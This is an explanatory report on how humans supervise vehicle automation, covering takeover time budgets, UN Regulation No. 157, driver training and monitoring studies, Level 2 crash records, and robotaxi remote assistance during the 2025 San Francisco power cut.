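Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set a new budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and deal with the hazard, and it allows for errors in the prediction. In an invented example, an attentive driver on an empty road might need two seconds to respond and a four-second buffer. A driver reading in heavy traffic might need five seconds and an eight-second buffer, because a harder situation takes longer to understand and to handle. At 30 metres per second, the car would have to issue the request 180 metres before the hazard for the first driver and 390 metres before it for the second.

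Across ten of the tabulated studies, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That estimate is a rough starting point, because it depends on the budgets that researchers chose to test, which were often round numbers. A more direct experiment, on drivers fatigued by monotony, compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

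According to Liang and colleagues, takeovers improve as drivers are given more time than they need to take over, but beyond a certain point extra time slowly makes takeovers worse. A driver who receives a request long before any visible problem may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

They have not yet put numbers on this curve, and its falling side needs careful interpretation because their idea of a good outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high while the other two decline. A regulator concerned only with crashes might therefore accept a longer time budget than a carmaker concerned with annoyed customers. Not all drivers dislike long budgets, since older people in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

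The harder objection to the proposal is that the car has to predict the takeover time before it issues the request. Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect this time, many of which affect each other. Overestimating the time might irritate a driver, but underestimating it could cause a crash. Drivers who are unusually slow to take over most need a longer time budget, and their takeover times are probably the hardest to predict.

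Even a perfect prediction doesn't help if the car detects the problem too late. A car can give 13 seconds' notice of roadworks that are on its map, but not of a crate that falls off the lorry in front. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles instead of more work on new alerts.

### Measuring whether a driver is ready

Researchers have had some success predicting takeovers in simulators. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on data from the ten seconds before each takeover request, including eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the driver's current task and the car's motion. The system was 96% accurate in predicting whether the driver would respond, 93% accurate in predicting how quickly and 83% accurate in predicting how well. Earlier systems were 61% to 79% accurate on comparable problems.

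However, DeepTake sorted takeover times into only three classes, so the car could predict that a driver will be slow without knowing whether to allow eight seconds or 15. At 93% accuracy, about one prediction in 14 is also wrong, which may be too many if the mistakes involve the slowest drivers. The researchers suggest a less demanding use, in which the car predicts a poor takeover and warns the driver to engage less with their other task.

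The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues rates possible inputs by how well researchers have tested them. Wheel and pedal sensors and measurements of the surrounding traffic have the strongest support. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising but can fail in poor light or when something blocks the view. Heart-rate trackers and similar devices are sensitive to movement and other interference, so the review treats them as optional.

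*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals help explain what drivers do. In a simulator, 38 people took over when there was a pedestrian in the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. They met each hazard three times, once with no other task, once during a conversation and once during a memory exercise. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and blood flow in the front of the brain.

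The type of hazard had the largest effect. Drivers took longer to deal with the pedestrian than with the crashed car, and their manoeuvres varied more. This makes sense, because a crashed car stays still but drivers have to keep guessing what a pedestrian will do. The other tasks had smaller effects on how drivers controlled the car, and the bodily signals were less consistent. These results suggest that a system that monitors only the driver will miss much of what makes a takeover difficult.

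The experiment is a limited guide to small differences in timing. The simulator recorded the car's motion only once a second, which is coarse for an event that may last only a few seconds. The researchers measured the time from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared, so their measure is not a takeover time. A recording mistake also made the brain data from nine participants unusable, and such data would be harder to collect in an ordinary car than in a laboratory.

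### Ten seconds under Regulation No. 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, already requires carmakers to give drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop. The car may begin to stop sooner after a severe failure.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments, and a little more than the average takeover time plus buffer in Liang's review (8.65 seconds in total). It would still be too short for some of the slowest drivers.

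In many experiments, a driver who did nothing would hit an obstacle when the time budget ran out. By contrast, the regulation requires an approved car to handle failures and emergencies itself during the transition, and to stop if the driver does not respond. If a problem is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the gentle braking normally expected under the rule, takes about 520 metres.

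The ten-second minimum has stayed the same while the permitted speed has more than doubled. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW's page *ALKS* describes the original version as mainly a traffic-jam assistant, limited to 60 km/h in a single lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* reports that amendments that came into force in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one, and the driver has to understand faster traffic in the same time.

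Cars on sale have changed more slowly than the rule. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page updated in May 2026, describes these systems as among the first on the market to let a driver safely hand over control. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, for speeds up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025. At that speed the car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. Below the legal maximum speed, the sensors have less distance to cover and the driver faces a simpler scene, often behind another vehicle in slow traffic.

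The regulation also addresses some causes of driver delay. When the car issues a takeover request, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens, which helps the driver notice the request and stop the other task. The car cannot switch off what is playing on a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices cause one of the longest delays in the experiments.

When a driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm from the driver's gaze or head position that they are attentive before it ends automated driving. This is a better check than hands alone, but it does not prove that the driver understands the situation. Drivers can also override the system at any time by steering or braking deliberately.

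If a car gives its driver ten seconds to take over, a driver who takes over after two gives up eight seconds during which the car would have kept driving. A startled driver may do this, so a quick takeover can be more dangerous than a slow one. The participants who drifted out of their lane in the S-bend experiment had no such extra time.

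## Can ordinary drivers be trained or monitored to supervise as pilots do?

People who buy a Level 2 car must monitor its automation as a pilot would, but without a pilot's training. A short lesson can change how much drivers trust the automation, but they still become distracted within weeks. Sensors and cameras make drivers respond to alerts, but many drivers then learn how little they have to do to stop the alerts. Crash and insurance records contain no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than automatic emergency braking already does.

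### What drivers would have to learn

In 2019 Stephen Casner, who led the 2014 study of airline pilots' skills, and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego proposed minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars. They want carmakers to follow the airlines' example, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers*. When cockpits became automated, airlines first added pages to the manual, which grew from 342 pages for the Boeing 727 in 1970 to about 2,700 for the Airbus A320 by 2019. Airlines then taught pilots about the automation, their own limits and how the job had changed.

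Casner and Hutchins credit this teaching with the fall in airline crashes around the turn of the century. Their evidence is mainly that the two coincided, which is weak proof, as it was for crew resource management (CRM). Their list of what drivers need to know can still be useful even if they overstate how much the teaching helped airlines.

Drivers would learn what their own car's automation does, because systems with similar names can work very differently. A "lane-keeping" system may steer all the time, steer only when the car is about to leave its lane, or just sound a warning. Drivers would also learn when the system switches itself off, where the display shows this, and what can block its sensors, such as mud on the radar or a mattress on the roof that hangs over the camera. Some limits are hard to guess. For example, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car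 ahead, will probably not react in time if that car swerves around a stopped vehicle, because it needs time to detect the stopped vehicle.

Training would teach drivers that their vigilance will fade, that they will tend to rely on alarms and that most people overestimate how well they could take over. Casner and Hutchins admit that telling people about the limits of their attention has rarely helped much, though they think military and airline training has made some progress.

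Automation changes the driver's task. The car cannot drive itself for long, and the driver will probably be responsible for whatever happens. The automation is a tool, and having paid for it is not a reason to switch it on.

### One journey home

To help drivers decide when to use automation, Casner and Hutchins borrow a scheme that Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener devised for airline cockpits. It starts with a philosophy (why to use automation), then moves to policies (when to use it) and procedures (how to use it).

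She believes the automation makes her a calmer driver. She tends to change lanes to gain a few seconds, but with the system on, she has to switch it off, reset it and switch it on again each time, so she usually doesn't bother.

Her policies are to use it on open motorway, turn it off in roadworks and never use it when tired. She decided on them at home because the middle of a journey is a bad time to do so.

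The driver's procedures begin before she leaves, when she wipes the camera and radar. On the motorway she checks the display to make sure the system is on, then keeps her hands on the wheel and her foot near the brake. She has a separate rule for her foot because Loeb and colleagues found that drivers tended to move their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it.

Casner and Hutchins advise a driver who starts yawning to steer by hand rather than let the car do it, because automation reduces attention and a drowsy driver needs more to do. This is good advice if she is only a little tired. If she is about to fall asleep, steering by hand will not keep her awake for long, and a car that holds its lane is then safer than one that doesn't. She has no colleague to take over, so she should stop and sleep.

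### Does a short lesson work?

Casner and Hutchins cite two experiments in which very simple introductory advice affected how people saw and used automation. In one, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people incorrect information about how reliable a system was. In the other, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people an introduction that either raised or lowered their trust before a 17-minute simulated drive in a Level 3 car. Those whose introduction raised their trust looked at the road less. When an obstacle forced them to take over, they did so about 1.2 seconds later on average than the others. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

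That is a large effect for a few minutes of talk. But the drive came straight after the introduction, so the result does not show what a driver would remember a month later.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed drivers for longer. They lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks, after about 90 minutes of one-to-one training. The trainers stressed where the system works and its limits to groups A and B, and its benefits to group C. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time people spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as phones, screens, food and grooming.

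| Group | Training stressed | No automation, weeks 1–2 | Level 2, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Level 2, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limits | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | Limits | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | Benefits | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The effect of a warning seems to last about two weeks, and a sales pitch seems to do harm from the first day, but the study cannot establish either. Volvo dealers had updated the software between groups, and group C drove more than twice as much as either of the others. Groups A and B also used the system very little. Group B was distracted for 24.7% of only 0.6 hours of driving, or about nine minutes.

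In the study, an hour and a half with a personal instructor, far more than most owners will get, did not prevent distraction. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

### Obstacles to training

Ordinary driver education has a discouraging record. Teenagers who take it do not seem to crash less often than those who don't, and many American high schools have dropped it. Casner and Hutchins reply that most teenage crashes came from aggressive driving or alcohol, which more practice will not fix. They argue that training could help more with automation, because drivers misunderstand it and many want to learn.

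Training could correct drivers' ignorance of what an automated system can do. In a 2018 survey cited by the Association for Psychological Science, 11% of drivers believed they could nap, read a newspaper or watch a film while a motorway system was on. It is less clear how much training would help experienced users, some of whom still overestimate their systems despite using them regularly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed 600 regular users of Level 2 systems. According to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022), 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

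Owners rarely read the manual, and it may omit the information they most need. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. The owner's manual omits this limitation, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

Dealers could teach drivers, and 52% of drivers in one insurer's survey said they would like that, but researchers found that the quality of dealers' lessons varied greatly. People who hire or borrow a car get no lesson. Casner and Hutchins point out that each carmaker then depends on its rivals to have taught the driver something, but has little reason to teach its rivals' future customers. They therefore want lessons to focus more on principles that apply to any make of car and less on which button to press.

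Updates can change how a car behaves after its owner has learned to use it. One of the Volvo updates made the automated steering stay on in places where it used to switch off, and another changed the warnings. The dealer's paperwork explained little of this. *Learning by Deadly Example* (Bigelow, 2021) quotes Antonello De Galicia, a Jaguar Land Rover engineer who used to work at Airbus, as saying that the training of pilots and drivers is "not comparable".

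### Monitoring the driver

Monitoring does not depend on the driver remembering any training. Some cars sense small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver is holding it. Others use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the system detects signs that the driver has stopped paying attention, it issues alerts that become harder to ignore. The alerts start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into a swerve.

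Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which at the time relied on the steering wheel alone:

| Stage | Display | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, an instruction to turn it slightly and a flashing blue light | None | Keeps driving |
| 2 | Red hands and faster flashing | One short tone | Keeps driving |
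| 3 | Red hands and still faster flashing | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that automated steering is unavailable | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

The silent first stage can last about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 470 metres. The system sometimes skips stages.

Mueller and colleagues lent these cars to 14 people for a month. None had used such a system before, and each had half an hour of instruction and an hour of practice on the road. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Nearly all (98%) ended at the first stage.

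Over the month, drivers got better at responding to the alerts but not at avoiding them. Alerts that ended at the first stage were 26% more frequent per mile in the fourth week than in the first, while alerts that escalated were 64% less frequent. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, though one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16 lockouts. Around the alerts, drivers also spent more time with both hands off the wheel as the weeks went by.

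The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car required a response. The researchers find this somewhat encouraging, since people who adapt so readily to a weak safeguard might adapt to a strict one too. That seems right, but they adapt to whatever the sensor measures. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it. Drivers silenced 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. IIHS president David Harkey said people learn from such a system that paying attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

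With only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, the exact percentages may not hold for other owners.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to fool. The Ford Mustang Mach-E has one, and its BlueCruise mode lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. In early 2024, two of these cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. In both cases, neither the car nor the driver braked.

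The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February. A car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the lane, and behind it was a stopped Honda, much as in Casner and Hutchins's example. The camera recorded where the Ford's driver looked in the last five seconds:

1. at the central screen for 1.4 seconds
2. at the road for 0.4 seconds
3. at the screen for 1.6 seconds
4. at the road for 0.4 seconds
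5. at the screen for 1 second
6. at the road for 0.2 seconds

BlueCruise issued an alert only after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a glance back of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The system therefore classified the driver as attentive, although the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car must detect when short glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system that met this standard might well have alerted the San Antonio driver. He might not have heeded it, though, because he had already received two alerts, the second eight seconds before the crash, and soon looked back at the screen.

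In the second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March, a driver impaired by alcohol was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. A still image shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held there, the system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

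The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and attributed it partly to overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors included the San Antonio car's inability to detect the Honda and, in Philadelphia, a design that allowed the driver to speed. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The engineers, like those at Uber, worried about false alarms, because a car that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle might brake hard in fast traffic.

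One remedy is to give drivers more to do, such as letting them steer a little without switching the system off. Drivers used to such systems are more willing to step in when things get difficult, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). But BlueCruise already allowed this, and neither driver was steering.

### Recommendations and responses

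The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to require driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. It wants these systems to add up short glances away from the road and detect whether the driver is looking at a phone or the road. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the same improvements, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding.

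Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and that Ford would give the recommendations "serious consideration". The first point is true, since the monitor worked as Ford designed it, but it is a weak defence because the design was the problem.

NHTSA has been slow to develop standards for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked it to do so with SAE International, the standards body that defined the automation levels. NHTSA later said that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA could do the work alone, but it is still doing research. NTSB member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", according to Shepardson. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

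The NTSB also wants Level 2 cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash, which no federal rule requires. NHTSA had planned to consider such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025. Without good records, it is hard to judge reports like Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), which found that the federal records were partly redacted. A system can also be on shortly before a crash without having caused it. In June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Investigators then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

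### Do Level 2 cars crash less often?

Insurance claims are a better guide to whether Level 2 systems make driving safer overall than investigations of individual crashes, which cannot count the crashes the systems prevent. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding the Level 2 system brought no further reduction. In BMWs, adding a Level 2 system also made no significant difference beyond that of the simpler features.

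Claims include many low-speed bumps in places where drivers would not use the system, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police reports of the kinds of crash that Level 2 might prevent. On motorway-type roads, Rogues with the system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, so something else about those cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the Rogues with the system were more likely to have them. In BMWs, Level 2 had no significant effect on the crashes she could compare.

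Features that step in only when there is danger have a much better record. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, emergency braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and the fullest set of features with 39% fewer.

These studies do not show that Level 2 systems cause crashes either, which is a little surprising given how distracted their users are. Perhaps the car's steady steering and following distance make up for some of the inattention. Owners may also use the systems too little for any effect to show, and neither the claims nor the police reports recorded whether the system was on. The Nissans and BMWs date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse.

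## Do aviation's lessons fit people who supervise vehicles remotely?

Some of aviation's lessons fit, but most of this work is closer to an air traffic controller's job than an airline pilot's. A remote assistant answers short questions from many vehicles and watches none of them continuously. Lapses in attention matter less than in a cockpit because the vehicle requests help when it needs it. The bigger dangers are that hundreds of vehicles request help at once, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025, or that an assistant gives a wrong answer and the vehicle acts on it. A remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, is more like a military drone pilot.

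### How a robotaxi asks for help

In early 2026 Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating them. Their procedures differ in detail, but a request runs roughly like this:

1. The vehicle meets something it is unsure about, such as an unusual road closure. It stops or keeps driving, and sends a question or a proposed plan.
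2. Software passes the request to a free assistant. At Waymo, the assistant must have passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras.
4. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The vehicle checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different vehicle.

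Waymo says its remote assistants answer a car's request for help within seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the situation itself before the answer arrives. In one of its examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. At Motional, another robotaxi company, assistants can see outside the car but not into the cabin. Zoox's assistants can also see the car's planned actions. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send staff to the car.

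Remote driving is continuous, so any delay in the data link matters much more. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels four metres in that time.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that said its staff may take direct control. They may do so only as a last resort, when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car will not exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. A specially trained employee can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

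### Who does the work

The table combines the companies' letters with further answers that they gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Where assistants work | Typical shift | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours, day or night | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | Not stated | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
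| Nuro | United States | Not stated | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | 7½ hours of active work, plus breaks | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 9 hours, some overnight | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Not stated | 333 at worst |

Only Waymo gave enough information to work out how many vehicles each person serves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The number on the road per person is lower, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The 43 figure is also out of date, because Waymo had expanded from six US cities in February to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

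About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported, and no other company in the group uses overseas staff. The assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and Waymo trains them on US road rules. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and deal with the police.

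Markey's office objects to both the distance and the licences. The distance matters little for this kind of work, because it adds only a tenth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. The licences are a more serious concern, because an assistant may have to judge a road scene in a country where they have never driven.

Training also varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo's assistants must requalify every six months. If they make a mistake, they immediately lose their certification until they retrain.

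The companies' fatigue policies also differ. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and says that taking a tired person off duty is never disciplinary. Aurora bans retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue. Tesla says that assistants who report fatigue need not continue, but also that "drowsy or fatigued driving" may lead to dismissal. An assistant who reads both of Tesla's statements might reasonably decide not to report fatigue, as some airline pilots do.

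### What the companies keep to themselves

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also argued that the raw number isn't very informative, because most requests need no human answer. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without the number.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its software got better at driving around such obstacles, but the total number of sessions could have risen or fallen.

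The best public numbers on remote help are old and come from Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. In November 2023 Cruise told CNBC that its cars received remote help every four to five miles and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive said assistants were helping each car 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would keep 60 to 120 assistants busy at once. Waymo has 70 on duty, so its cars very probably need less help than Cruise's did.

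### How often calls collide

Some simple queueing arithmetic shows what a staffing ratio can and can't reveal. Suppose each car needs a human answer once an hour, on average, and each answer takes about 30 seconds. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, then:

average wait = answering time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

The share of time busy is also the chance that a new request finds the assistant already occupied.

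| Cars served by one assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 6 seconds |
| 43 | 36% | 17 seconds |
| 80 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 100 | 83% | 2½ minutes |

Going from 20 cars to 100 makes the assistant five times as busy but makes the average wait 25 times as long. At 120 cars, requests arrive as fast as the assistant can answer them, and any backlog tends to grow. (In reality a waiting car makes no new requests, which shortens the longest waits a little.)

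Real companies do better than this because assistants share the work. On the same assumptions, 3,000 cars would keep 25 people busy on average, so with 70 on duty someone would nearly always be free. Even with 35 on duty, only about 4% of requests would have to wait. If each of those 35 people had their own group of 86 cars instead, about 71% of requests would have to wait. A high number of vehicles per person is therefore not alarming in itself.

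Sharing assistants works because cars normally need help at different times, but a power cut or road closure can make many need it at once. If all 43 cars assigned to one assistant call at the same moment, the last one waits 21 minutes. Pooling 70 assistants across 3,000 cars doesn't shorten the wait, because every assistant is busy. The cars may also call again at the next dark traffic light, so the queue can refill as it empties.

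### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that these cars wait for an answer, and that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If all 829 had asked at once, and 70 free assistants had each taken 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about five and a half minutes.

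The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded the usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though some were due to ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to come and move the car in up to 64 of them.

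The city's account, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes the effect on emergency services:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stationary Waymo on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
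| 5:32 p.m. | The city reports a second fire and tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo then blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who is trying to have that car moved is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck robotaxis peak, after Waymo has suspended its service. |

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline.

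The surge cannot explain all the problems, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests became unusually frequent. The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the later part of the evening. The cars stopped and requested help from remote staff, as designed, but the company had not planned for so many requests at once.

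Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in this kind of request and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both changes reduce the number of requests without adding staff. They should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure would lead to different requests. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city.

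### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

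Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said what the assistant could see.

Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident, in which the car was safer before it consulted anyone, shows a gap in that protection. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It has much less evidence for rejecting a person's answer about what something means, because it requests that help when its own interpretation is uncertain.

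Markey's office wondered whether the remote assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so the licence explanation is unlikely. The assistant may simply have answered too quickly, as people who answer hundreds of short questions sometimes do, and as the Dallas crew did when they confirmed their flaps without looking. This risk may be greatest when an assistant mostly approves the car's proposals, which are nearly always right.

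### Pilot, dispatcher, controller or drone crew?

An airline pilot is responsible for one aircraft for the whole flight, while a remote assistant moves from one vehicle to the next and has little to watch in between.

Airline dispatchers work on the ground, plan flights jointly with the captain and follow several flights at once. Aurora likens its assistants to the dispatchers who advise truck drivers. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers monitor a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey.

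McNamara is right that the duties differ, but the difference doesn't entirely favor Waymo. A dispatcher already knows the flight's destination and the weather when a captain calls with a problem, while a Waymo assistant has to work out the situation from scratch in seconds.

US rules don't let airlines schedule a dispatcher for more than ten hours in a row, so Aurora's 12-hour shifts would be illegal in an airline's dispatch office. The rules don't limit how many flights a dispatcher can handle, and require only that an airline have enough dispatchers to control every flight properly.

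**Controllers.** An air traffic controller also deals with many vehicles at once, mostly through brief exchanges, while someone else operates them. The work has both busy and very quiet periods, and airports have learned to treat the quiet ones as a safety risk. In March 2011 the only controller in the tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport fell asleep on his fourth consecutive night shift, and two airliners landed without any contact with the tower. The FAA then added a second controller to the night shift there. In Britain, controllers must normally take a 30-minute break after no more than two hours at their position.

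Controllers also follow a routine when they change places. The one leaving goes through a checklist of traffic, weather and unfinished tasks, and the one arriving formally accepts responsibility. Most robotaxi requests last seconds, so there is nothing to hand over, but remote assistants also deal with collisions. When a Waymo struck a schoolchild in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The response to a collision like that can easily continue past the end of a shift, and the next assistant needs to know what the police have been told.

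The most valuable lesson from air traffic control is to act before controllers are overwhelmed. When a piece of airspace is about to get too busy, traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground. Zoox told Markey that it similarly tracks how busy its assistants are, and can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Waymo took cars out of service in San Francisco, but not until nearly an hour after the surge began.

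Military drone pilots are the best comparison for remote drivers, and research on them is also relevant to assistants with too little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated drones for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and one of these did well by returning his attention to the task at intervals. Distraction is therefore not always harmful when the work is occasional.

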